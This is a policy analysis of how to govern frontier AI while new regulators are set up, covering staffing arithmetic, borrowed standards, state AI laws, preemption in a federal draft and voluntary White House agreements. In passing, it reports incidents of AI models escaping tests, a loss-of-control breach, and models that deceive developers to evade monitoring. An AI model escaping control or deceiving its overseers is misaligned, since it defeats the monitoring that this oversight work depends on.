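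In 2025 ministers announced that they would move the Building Safety Regulator out of the Health and Safety Executive, add 100 technical staff and create a fast-track process. People in the industry told *Building* that these changes barely began to address the problem. That view was too pessimistic about new towers, where the median approval time fell from 43 weeks to 22 within a year. For repairs to outside walls it fell only from 43 to 33. By the summer of 2026 the regulator had 176 internal staff as well as outside help, according to the Smoke Control Association's *Latest data reveals rise in Gateway 2 approvals*.

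Understaffing cannot have been the only cause of the delays. When the median wait for new towers was 43 weeks, the regulator approved 39 percent of them, compared with 92 percent a year later, so many early applicants had probably misunderstood what it wanted. Missing documents remain a problem at gateway 3, the check before residents move in. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) records 42 decisions at that gateway in twelve weeks, including 11 in which the regulator declared the application invalid.

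The regulator also began sending cases in batches to outside assessors, who returned a full assessment in a median of four weeks, according to International Fire and Safety Journal's *BSR gateway 2 approvals rise to 71%* (2026). An approval for a new tower took 22 weeks, so most of that time must have gone on waiting, corrections and the final decision. An AI body could face similar delays if it hires testers but is late to publish guidance on what developers should submit.

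### Thirty models and twenty testers

An AI testing body would have less time for each case than the building regulator. The standards body that Hassabis proposed would receive models up to thirty days before release, voluntarily at first. Whether a body can keep to such a window depends mainly on three numbers, and the ones below are assumptions, because testing bodies do not usually publish the effort behind a review:

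- Developers submit 30 models a year. OpenAI released six flagships in the year before August 2026, and five developers at that pace would produce 30.
- Each review takes 40 person-weeks, for example ten people working for four weeks.
- Twenty testers are at work on an average day. A unit of 36 might have about that many left after leave, management, legal questions and its other duties.

The 20 testers can form two teams of ten. Each team completes 13 reviews a year, so together they manage 26, four fewer than they need.

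Suppose the models arrive evenly, about one every twelve days. The teams start on the first two on arrival and finish each in 28 days. The third model arrives on day 24, but neither team is free until day 28, so the developer gets the result almost 32 days after submitting it. The fourth result takes just as long, and the wait then grows with every second model. The thirtieth result comes 79 days after submission. At the end of the year the teams have finished 25 reviews, have two under way and have not started on three.

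A 13 percent shortfall has made 28 of the 30 reviews late. Depending on the default rule, the models in those reviews either ship before the testers finish or wait up to seven weeks beyond the window.

Real releases also come in clusters. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI released flagship models two days apart. If three developers submitted models on the same day, the third would get its result on day 56, even if both teams had been idle for a month beforehand. The body would need 30 testers to handle three models at once, although 23 would be enough for the yearly total.

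The number of testers needed on an average day is the number of models times the person-weeks per review, divided by 52. The last column gives the yearly shortfall if the body has only 20 testers.

| Models a year | Person-weeks per review | Testers needed | Reviews missed each year with 20 testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| 30 | 40 | 23 | 4 |
| 30 | 80 | 46 | 17 |
| 60 | 20 | 23 | 8 |
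| 60 | 40 | 46 | 34 |
| 60 | 80 | 92 | 47 |

The body should probably examine major updates as well as new models, given how much the second version of Mythos Preview improved on the first. If it does, sixty models a year is a realistic number. The largest staffing figure is close to the number of technical staff at the British institute in 2025, but those staff also do research and take leave.

The effort per review is the most uncertain of the three numbers. Software can run many of the tests, which would reduce the effort, but people still have to judge whether a surprising result means real danger. A new body could record the hours it spends on its first five reviews and use them to redo this calculation. If it is short of testers, it can save time by giving full reviews only to models that do much better than their predecessors on a quick first test.

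### Borrowed staff, special pay and industry money

Secondment, in which another organisation lends an employee for a year or two, is the quickest way to get testers. Someone from a frontier developer knows how current models work, but will usually return to a company that would like to know about its rivals' models and the regulator's tests. The body can keep such people away from their employer's cases, but it is harder to stop them taking back what they learned about competitors. Universities and other government departments have less to gain from that information, though few of them have AI specialists to spare.

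The AI Office can also appoint members of its 60-person Scientific Panel to carry out evaluations. In the example with 30 models, if every panel member gave four weeks a year, they would supply 240 person-weeks, enough for six reviews, which would cover the shortfall of four reviews. But the experts have other jobs and might not be free in the week when three models arrive.

Higher pay helped the British institute, and a founding law can allow higher pay by exempting some posts from the civil-service pay scale. The law can also let the body hire specialists without the usual competition, or hire foreign citizens. Skipping the competition makes favouritism easier, and foreign staff may take longer to vet for secret work. Large salaries can be unpopular. The PCAOB's first board members drew criticism in 2003 for paying themselves about $450,000 a year, more than the president earned. Even a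 generous government will not match the best offers from AI companies, so it has to rely partly on people who want to do public work.

Industry fees can pay for such salaries, but they create a conflict of interest. The Council on Foreign Relations compares the risk with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies issuing securities paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American brokers and the model for Hassabis's plan, tries to limit the conflict by having more public members than industry members on its board. Critics still worry that the public members' interests may shift over time. An AI body would also depend on far fewer companies than FINRA does. If five developers each paid a fifth of its budget, one of them could put a fifth of the staff's salaries at risk by threatening to leave the country.

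A fee fixed by law is safer than one the body has to negotiate, because a developer cannot withhold it after a bad result. Congress went further with the PCAOB and charged most of its cost to publicly traded companies rather than to the auditors it inspects. AI has no equally obvious group to charge, though large business customers might be an option.

Fees also arrive too late to pay for the first hires, because the body has to identify the companies before it can bill them. Congress solved this for the PCAOB by letting the Treasury advance its first-year costs. The CFPB could draw money from the Federal Reserve as soon as the president signed Dodd-Frank, a year before it took over its main powers. An AI law could provide a similar advance, enough to pay for a head, a small testing team and a secure place to work.

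Several bodies can also share testing tools instead of each building its own. The Council on Foreign Relations proposes separating the jobs of writing safety specifications, building the tools and evaluating the models. Under its plan, AI companies would help pay for shared tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that produces benchmarks, but would not fund decisions about what counts as safe. This seems sensible because a safety threshold, unlike a shared computer system, can favour whoever helped to set it.

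Under this plan, a developer that helps build a test would still learn what the test measures and could train a model to do well on it, so the body would have to write some of its own tests and keep them secret.

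## Keeping rules in force before the new body has written any

Even a body with good tests needs rules on what developers must do about the results. Ofcom spent most of its seventeen months preparing rules of this kind. A legislature can have binding rules sooner if it lets the new body adopt rules someone else has written, lets it issue rules first and consult afterwards, or leaves older laws in force until the body can replace them.

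### Borrowed standards

When OSHA opened in April 1971, section 6(a) of its founding act gave the labor secretary two years to turn existing standards into law without first proposing them, inviting comments or holding hearings. Some came from private bodies such as the American National Standards Institute, whose standards were voluntary. Others were federal rules that had bound only certain employers, such as government contractors. The secretary had to adopt every standard except those that would not make workers safer.

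OSHA published the first set of standards after a month. By late August it had enforceable rules on ladders, wiring, machine guards and about 400 chemicals in workplace air. Under the normal procedure, OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a major standard between 1981 and 2010, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

The private committees had not written their standards for inspectors to enforce. One standard prescribed the shape of toilet seats, and employers complained so much about such details that OSHA revoked 928 provisions in 1978. Many standards also used "should" where a law needs "shall". When OSHA changed "should" to "shall" in a rule on scaffolds, a federal appeals court refused to enforce the new version, because section 6(a) let the agency adopt standards only without changes.

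The chemical limits caused more lasting trouble. Most came from a 1968 list by a professional association of industrial hygienists. In 1989 OSHA tightened 212 limits and added 164 for chemicals that had none. An appeals court struck down all these changes in 1992 because the agency had not shown for each chemical that the old limit left a significant risk and that employers could meet the new one. The old limits returned, and most still apply. An employer may legally expose workers to 500 parts per million of n-hexane, a solvent that damages nerves, although the government's own research institute recommends no more than 50.

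Congress should have put the time limit on the rules OSHA adopted through the shortcut, not on the shortcut itself. OSHA lost the shortcut in 1973, but those rules never expired, and it could tighten them only by the slow procedure.

The PCAOB began with the auditing standards of the profession it was about to supervise. It adopted the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' standards as they stood on 16 April 2003, nine days before the Securities and Exchange Commission declared the board ready. Auditors could keep working under familiar rules, and the board's inspectors had standards to check their work against. The board also decided to write all later standards itself, so the profession lost control of the rules even though its old text stayed in force.

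The board called these standards interim, but some lasted two decades. One covered confirmations, which auditors use to check with a bank, for example, that a company's cash exists. The profession wrote that standard in the early 1990s, when auditors usually sent these requests by post, and the board did not adopt a full replacement until 2023.

A new AI body would have fewer existing rules to adopt, but it could use the disclosure duties in California's law, parts of the EU's Code of Practice, or the safety frameworks that developers publish. The frameworks are the nearest equivalent to the auditors' standards. Making them binding would stop a company from quietly dropping a promise, but it would also reward companies that had promised little.

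An expiry date on each borrowed rule would avoid OSHA's mistake. If every rule lapsed after two years unless the body readopted it, officials would have to review each one after some experience of using it. A body that fell behind could lose good rules along with bad ones, so the law might allow one short extension.

### Rules first, comments afterwards

American agencies can sometimes put a rule into force before seeking public comment. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires them to publish a proposal, consider comments and wait thirty days after publishing the final text. An agency may skip these steps for "good cause" if it explains why they would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. It can then issue an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately, and revise it later in response to comments.

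Courts accept good cause most readily when waiting could lead to deaths. In November 2021 the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, ordered the hospitals and nursing homes it pays to have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19. It argued that it could not consult first because winter was coming. In January 2022 the Supreme Court let the rule take effect. The agency had taken two months to write it, but the majority did not consider that too slow for an emergency.

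Commercial trouble is a weaker reason. In 2012 the EPA used an interim final rule to let the truck maker Navistar keep selling engines that exceeded an emissions limit if it paid a penalty. Competitors sued, and a federal appeals court struck down the rule because the only emergency was Navistar's. Courts are also sceptical when an agency caused the urgency by delaying, and they do not always treat a statutory deadline as good cause.

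An agency needs legal authority to make a rule, even in an emergency. On the day it allowed the Medicare rule, the Supreme Court blocked an emergency OSHA rule on vaccination or testing at large employers, because Congress had probably not given OSHA authority over a risk that people also face outside work. CAISSI has no power to make binding rules for developers, so it could not issue an emergency rule no matter how dangerous a model was.

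A legislature can avoid the dispute over good cause by ordering an interim final rule in the founding law. In October 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security six months to issue one on security at high-risk chemical plants, and the department published it the following April. Congress had intended the arrangement to last three years but kept extending it. In July 2023 it failed to agree on another extension, and the department lost its authority over the plants, which shows that an expiry date can end a rule that most legislators still want.

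Agencies also tend to leave interim rules as they are. The Government Accountability Office examined a sample of major rules that agencies had issued without a prior proposal between 2003 and 2010. Agencies had asked for comments on 77 of these rules, but never responded to the comments on 26 of those 77.

For frontier AI, this route works best for a narrow duty with an obvious safety purpose, such as reporting within a day that a model has broken out of a test. It works much less well for a general standard of acceptable risk, because the agency would miss technical criticism when it most needed it. If the standard had taken eighteen months to write, a court might also reasonably ask why there had been no time for comments.

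### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

Existing laws can stay in force without new rule-making. In the United States, the relevant laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* calls California the test bed for governing frontier models in the absence of federal action.

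All three require a large developer to publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk, which results would make it act, how it protects a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, and how it would respond to an incident. The developer must also publish a report with each new or substantially changed model. The table draws on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

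| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for ownership statements and whistleblower rules; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
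| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes, with an anonymous channel inside the company |
| Who can seek the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

These laws require companies to describe their safety measures but don't require the measures to be effective. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that under SB 53 a company could declare that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk, or drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, which complies with a bare-bones framework written in general terms. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise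 Institute, 2026) is more favorable, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That seems right for an interim measure, because a disclosure duty needs few inspectors, goes out of date slowly, and gives the later regulator a record to work from.

California has had the longest to put its law into practice, but many decisions remain open. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, offers state officials guidance on which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. It appeared in November, more than ten months after the law took effect. One of its contributors now works at the Office of Emergency Services, so the office has at least recruited someone who knows the subject. Outsiders will find it hard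 to judge how well the office handles incidents, because the law exempts incident reports from public-records requests.

California's SB 53 did badly in its first big test. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state considered the Hugging Face breach below the law's reporting threshold. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, stricter bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

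Newsom has since moved closer to that bill. In September he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of what the veto had stopped, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also told agencies to speed up work on two newly signed laws, one on independent organisations that verify AI systems and one on a register of AI auditors. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the resulting recommendations, which include minimum standards written by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These are still proposals, so developers in California remain subject only to the disclosure law and the state's other existing rules.

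### The preemption trap

Congress can displace all of these state rules on the day a federal law takes effect. If the federal body cannot yet do its work, developers then have neither state nor federal rules to obey. The moratorium that Congress considered in 2025 would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years and, as Bullock notes, replaced them with essentially nothing. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

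The Great American AI Act offers much more in exchange. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released it as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026 to gather comments before formally introducing it (Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). It would write CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) into law, authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, and let it pay specialists above the normal federal scale.

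Section 121 would preempt state law by barring states from establishing, continuing in effect or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. According to Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the ban would end three years after enactment and would not affect general laws, common-law claims or laws on how people use or deploy AI. To find out whether the draft would leave a gap between the old rules and the new ones, one has to compare each state rule with its federal replacement.

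| State rule | Federal replacement | Could it work from enactment? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and reports on new models | Very similar duties | Mostly, but minimum quality standards need further rules |
| Incident reports | To CAISI within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes, if CAISI can receive and read them |
| Yearly audits in Illinois, from 2028 | Audits every six months by a licensed organisation | No, because CAISI must first license the auditors |
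| Registration and ownership statements in New York and Illinois | None | No |
| Summaries of training data under California's AB 2013 | None, apart from a pilot template for documenting models | No |

The trap mostly doesn't apply to the first two rows. Their duties are in the bill itself, so enforcement would not have to wait for CAISI to finish its rules. Trahan's summary gives no later start date for these duties, and American statutes normally take effect on signature unless they provide otherwise. Federal and state attorneys general could seek court orders against a company that ignored the duties, and fines could reach $1 million a day.

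The federal duty to report incidents would be broader in one respect. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the draft does not require actual harm, so it might have covered a breach like the one at Hugging Face. But New York and Illinois developers would have fifteen days to file most reports instead of three, and the draft omits one kind of incident that the state laws include, in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

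The audits, however, would have to wait for CAISI to write rules on licensing auditors, withdrawing licences, conflicts of interest and the minimum content of an audit. Auditors would then need time to apply for licences and hire staff. Large developers would have to retain a licensed auditor within a year of enactment, which is optimistic if a body that writes its own safety rules usually needs seventeen to twenty-four months. The authorised $100 million would also be unavailable until Congress appropriated it separately.

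Suppose the president signed the draft on 1 July 2027 and CAISI needed twenty months, until 1 March 2029, to get the audit system working. The three-year ban on state laws would block Illinois's audit duty, which is due to start on 1 January 2028, so for fourteen months no developer would face the compulsory safety audits that Illinois would otherwise have required. Only sixteen months of the ban would remain once the federal audit system was working.

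Two rules in the table would disappear with no successor, including the registration rule that DIGIT is now preparing to enforce. DIGIT also depends on payments from large developers, so it could lose its income and staff as well as its main task. New York could presumably enforce its law again after the three years, but it would have to rebuild the office first.

The gap could be wider than this list suggests. A document from Trahan's office said that the bill would "federalize" the three frontier laws and also displace AB 2013 and part of California's law on labelling AI content, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock expects courts to go further, because in similar cases they have looked at what a state law does in practice, whatever its wording. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain meat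 because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only federal law could regulate. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state rule on chatbots if a company could obey it only by changing how it trains a model. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly displace a Texas law against developing AI for child sexual abuse material, which the draft's frontier provisions would not replace.

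### Why a sponsor might still want preemption on the first day

Supporters of early preemption want developers to work under one national rulebook. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists uniformity among the sponsors' main reasons for the bill. A model goes on sale in all fifty states at once, and its developer can hardly train a separate version for each one. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* adds that the draft largely preserves state authority over deployment and consumer uses, so it limits states less than earlier proposals did.

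Bullock opposes the draft as it stands but makes a strong case for federal action soon. No state agency can match the Commerce Department's experience writing complex rules, and building such expertise in AI takes years. Without a statute, the government improvises, as it did in June 2026 when it used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone. A law that leaves a few months without audits may be better than more decisions like that one.

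Preemption is also part of a political bargain. Obernolte, who had long wanted to displace state AI laws, accepted real safety duties in return for Trahan's agreement to preemption. If preemption came years after the duties, its supporters might fear it would never come and refuse to vote for the rest. States could also use the delay to pass many new laws.

These arguments support preemption more strongly than they support its timing. The three frontier laws impose little extra cost on a company that operates in all three states, and Davis Wright Tremaine considers them a national standard in practice. OpenAI has endorsed this pattern, which it calls "reverse federalism". Keeping the laws for another two years would not fragment the market much. That could change if California adopts its November recommendations, since a developer might then face a shutdown power or a research cap in only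 one state.

Congress could respond by barring states from adding new rules on model development from the day of enactment, while leaving existing state rules in force until the federal replacements are working. Developers would get a stable set of rules, and supporters of preemption would get part of what they want immediately. Safety advocates would still object, because the freeze would not address their complaints. Bullock worries most about the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, and Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained to Roll Call that the draft turns a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. The freeze would also be hard to defend if models became much more dangerous while it was in effect.

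A Senate bill under negotiation raises the same problem as the House draft. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted both a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws. A power to block releases takes more preparation than a disclosure duty, so overriding state laws on the first day would leave a longer gap before federal rules replaced them.

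### Preemption by equivalence

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a federal system that would leave state laws in force. A developer that complied with a federal duty would also satisfy a state requirement, but only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. States could still pass stricter laws. The system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

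This avoids most of the trap without any special date. Until a federal audit duty exists, for example, a developer has no federal alternative to Illinois's audit and must undergo that one. The approach is weaker if a federal duty takes effect before federal examiners can check compliance. The blueprint has the government examine every covered developer from the outset, which would require many specialists whom governments find hard to hire. If those examiners were not ready in time, a developer might claim to satisfy both federal and state law when nobody had checked either claim. The blueprint could also lead to long disputes over whether a federal rule is "at least as protective" as a state one.

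Its plan for private auditors has a useful answer to the first problem. The government would do all the examinations at first. Private organisations could take over part of the work in a given field, such as biological or cyber risks, only after the regulator had certified against fixed criteria that accredited organisations had enough capacity to do it. A drafter could apply the same condition to the handover from states to the federal government.

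The plan would be hard to pass because any state could add requirements. A company that wants one rulebook would not get it, and legislators who care mainly about uniformity would have little reason to support the plan.

### Tying preemption to a certified readiness date

Congress has used both parts of such a clause before. Under the 1970 workplace safety act, states kept their authority over any safety issue that had no federal standard in effect, so federal law took over one subject at a time. In 2002 Congress required more than written rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission had to determine that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) was organised and able to do its job.

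A clause for frontier AI could combine the two in this way:

1. Existing state laws on model development stay in force until the commerce secretary certifies that the matching federal function is ready. Disclosure, incident reporting and audits each get their own certificate.
2. The Act lists the criteria. For audits, they would be final rules, enough licensed auditors for every large developer, staff to review the reports, and money that Congress has already appropriated.
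3. The department's inspector general publishes an opinion on the evidence before the certificate takes effect.
4. The matching state rules give way ninety days later. A savings clause lets states finish cases about earlier breaches.
5. Any expiry date for preemption runs from that day instead of from enactment.

The table applies the audit part of this clause to the earlier example.

| Date | Preemption on enactment | Preemption on readiness |
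|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2027: president signs | Illinois loses its power to require audits | Illinois keeps it |
| 1 January 2028 | No audits start | Illinois audit duty starts |
| 1 July 2028 | Federal audit duty applies, but there are no licensed auditors | Illinois duty continues |
| 1 March 2029: federal system ready | Federal audits start | Secretary issues the certificate |
| 30 May 2029 | Federal audits continue | Federal audits replace those in Illinois |
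| End of three-year preemption | 1 July 2030 | 30 May 2032 |

Developers would face some duplication before the handover, but the state laws already limit it. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that all three laws let a developer comply by meeting a designated federal standard that is substantially equivalent. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include audits at least as rigorous as its own. A federal readiness clause would extend this approach by also requiring that the new body be able to enforce the standard.

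A secretary under pressure from industry might certify too early. Published criteria and an outside opinion make a false certificate easier to challenge in court. A secretary who dislikes the law might never certify, leaving the states to do the work indefinitely. The Act could therefore set a date by which the secretary must either certify or explain to Congress what is missing, with state law staying in force in the meantime.

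Developers would also not know when the federal rules would replace the state ones. The EU dropped a similar conditional date for its high-risk AI rules in favor of fixed ones. The uncertainty would be less of a problem here, because an American developer would know which state rules to follow until the change and would have ninety days' notice of it.

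## Using voluntary agreements as a bridge

The House draft is not yet law, so for now the U.S. government oversees frontier models mainly through agreements that developers are free to leave. It has testing agreements with five developers, an executive order that invites developers to share new models before release, and an accord on internal controls that six companies signed in September 2026. These agreements can cover part of the risk until a body with legal powers takes over. How much they cover depends on who can check whether a company is complying and what happens if it isn't.

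### Testing agreements with five developers

On 5 May 2026 CAISSI, then still called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

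Under the agreements, government evaluators can test a model before and after its public release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version with weakened safeguards or none. Testing can take place in classified facilities, with specialists from other agencies. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. If the count began with the first agreements, that is about two a month, which is a respectable pace for such a small centre.

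CAISI knows which models a developer has sent it, but it has no right to learn about the others. NIST announced no minimum notice period, no rule on which models a developer must submit and no penalty for withdrawing. NIST also calls changes that developers make after a test "voluntary product improvements". If evaluators find that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack, the developer decides what to do about it. Customers and Congress can check even less, because CAISI has published no results since the summer.

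### Executive Order 14409 and its thirty days

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary procedure:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
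2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the thirty days end when the trusted partners get the model, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The public may have to wait longer. The order also covers models based only on their cyber abilities, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking could fall outside it.

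Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The government therefore cannot use the order to stop a developer from releasing a model twelve days into the thirty-day period, or without submitting it at all. A developer also cannot sue the government under the order if officials keep the model too long, because under section 5(c) the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

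Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of the order allowed the government more time, up to 90 days. Trump cancelled the signing of that draft on 21 May and told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the United States' lead over China, according to Fortune (2026).

The order does not penalize developers for staying out, but in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the corporate law firm Skadden warn that non-participants may find it harder to win government contracts or get federal help with cybersecurity. Developers also know that the government has other tools, since it used export controls that same month to force Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market.

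### A framework that only the companies have seen

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the detailed framework, and they met the 1 August deadline, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Three days later, officials presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, who agreed to take part. The administration did not publish the framework, which was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed what remained unclear in *The Many Open Questions*.

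Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from people who were briefed on it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Under the framework, companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. Officials from several agencies review it, so no single agency is responsible for the review. The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, although the Chinese ones are among the models that worry Washington most.

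Under one reported term, the model stays in a high-security environment during the review, and the developer's own employees have limited access to it. If that is accurate, the framework goes further than most proposals for regulation by restricting a company's internal use of an unreleased model. Neither New York's law nor California's does this. But nobody outside the arrangement can confirm that any company has complied.

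The secrecy has annoyed people who otherwise disagree about AI regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" negotiated behind closed doors. Conner also describes it as de facto licensing. Both complaints can be right, because a secret framework may be too weak to stop a large company with good lawyers and still frighten a small one that has never seen the terms.

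The test should probably stay secret so that developers cannot train for it, but that does not justify hiding who does the review, how long it may take or what a company has promised. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already do classified work and do not depend on developers' money. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. An extra assessor would need time, and the window is only thirty days.

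### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking into other systems.
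- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An outside auditor or evaluator that checks the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

Unlike the thirty-day review, these controls also cover a company's own testing, where the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta began.

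The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. It also had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before an auditor has examined any of its models.

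Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements, but the history of accounting supports the point. Before Congress created the PCAOB, accountants supervised one another, and companies such as Enron passed their audits.

The task force is the closest thing the accord has to a government monitor. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, it adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force's leaders have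 warned companies that they will not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility, but their first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. They have not said what they would do to a company that ignored this warning.

Ordinary law can help enforce voluntary agreements to some extent. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives its customers, and investors can sue one that misleads them. A developer that announced an audit and never held one would therefore be taking a legal risk, but it could probably avoid that risk by hiring a friendly auditor and showing it little.

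### How companies kept earlier promises

The accord resembles the commitments that seven companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. According to the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the commitments included security testing before release, carried out partly by independent experts. The models of that time are obsolete and the administration has changed, so the commitments now matter mainly as evidence of how well companies keep such promises over time.

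*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang et al., 2025) turned the eight commitments into a list of checkable actions and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over 50 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

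These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guarded its weights well and told nobody would still get a zero. Actual security in 2025 was probably better than 17 percent suggests, but the public had no way to know. This is a weakness in the commitments, which did not require companies to show what they had done.

A second set of promises, made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, was easier to check because it had a deadline. Companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The research group METR counted twelve published frameworks from the twenty signatories by March 2025. That is better than one might expect from promises without penalties, although some of the frameworks were thin and xAI's was a draft.

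The same promises also provide an example of a disputed breach. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety documentation about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it had kept them. Nobody had the job of deciding who was right, and the dispute ended without a decision.

More recent scores cover general safety practices rather than particular promises. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025, outside experts graded eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, with a C+ each, and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, got grades in the D range. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, which may affect what it measures. Nobody can score the September accord yet, because its first deadlines fall on 31 December.

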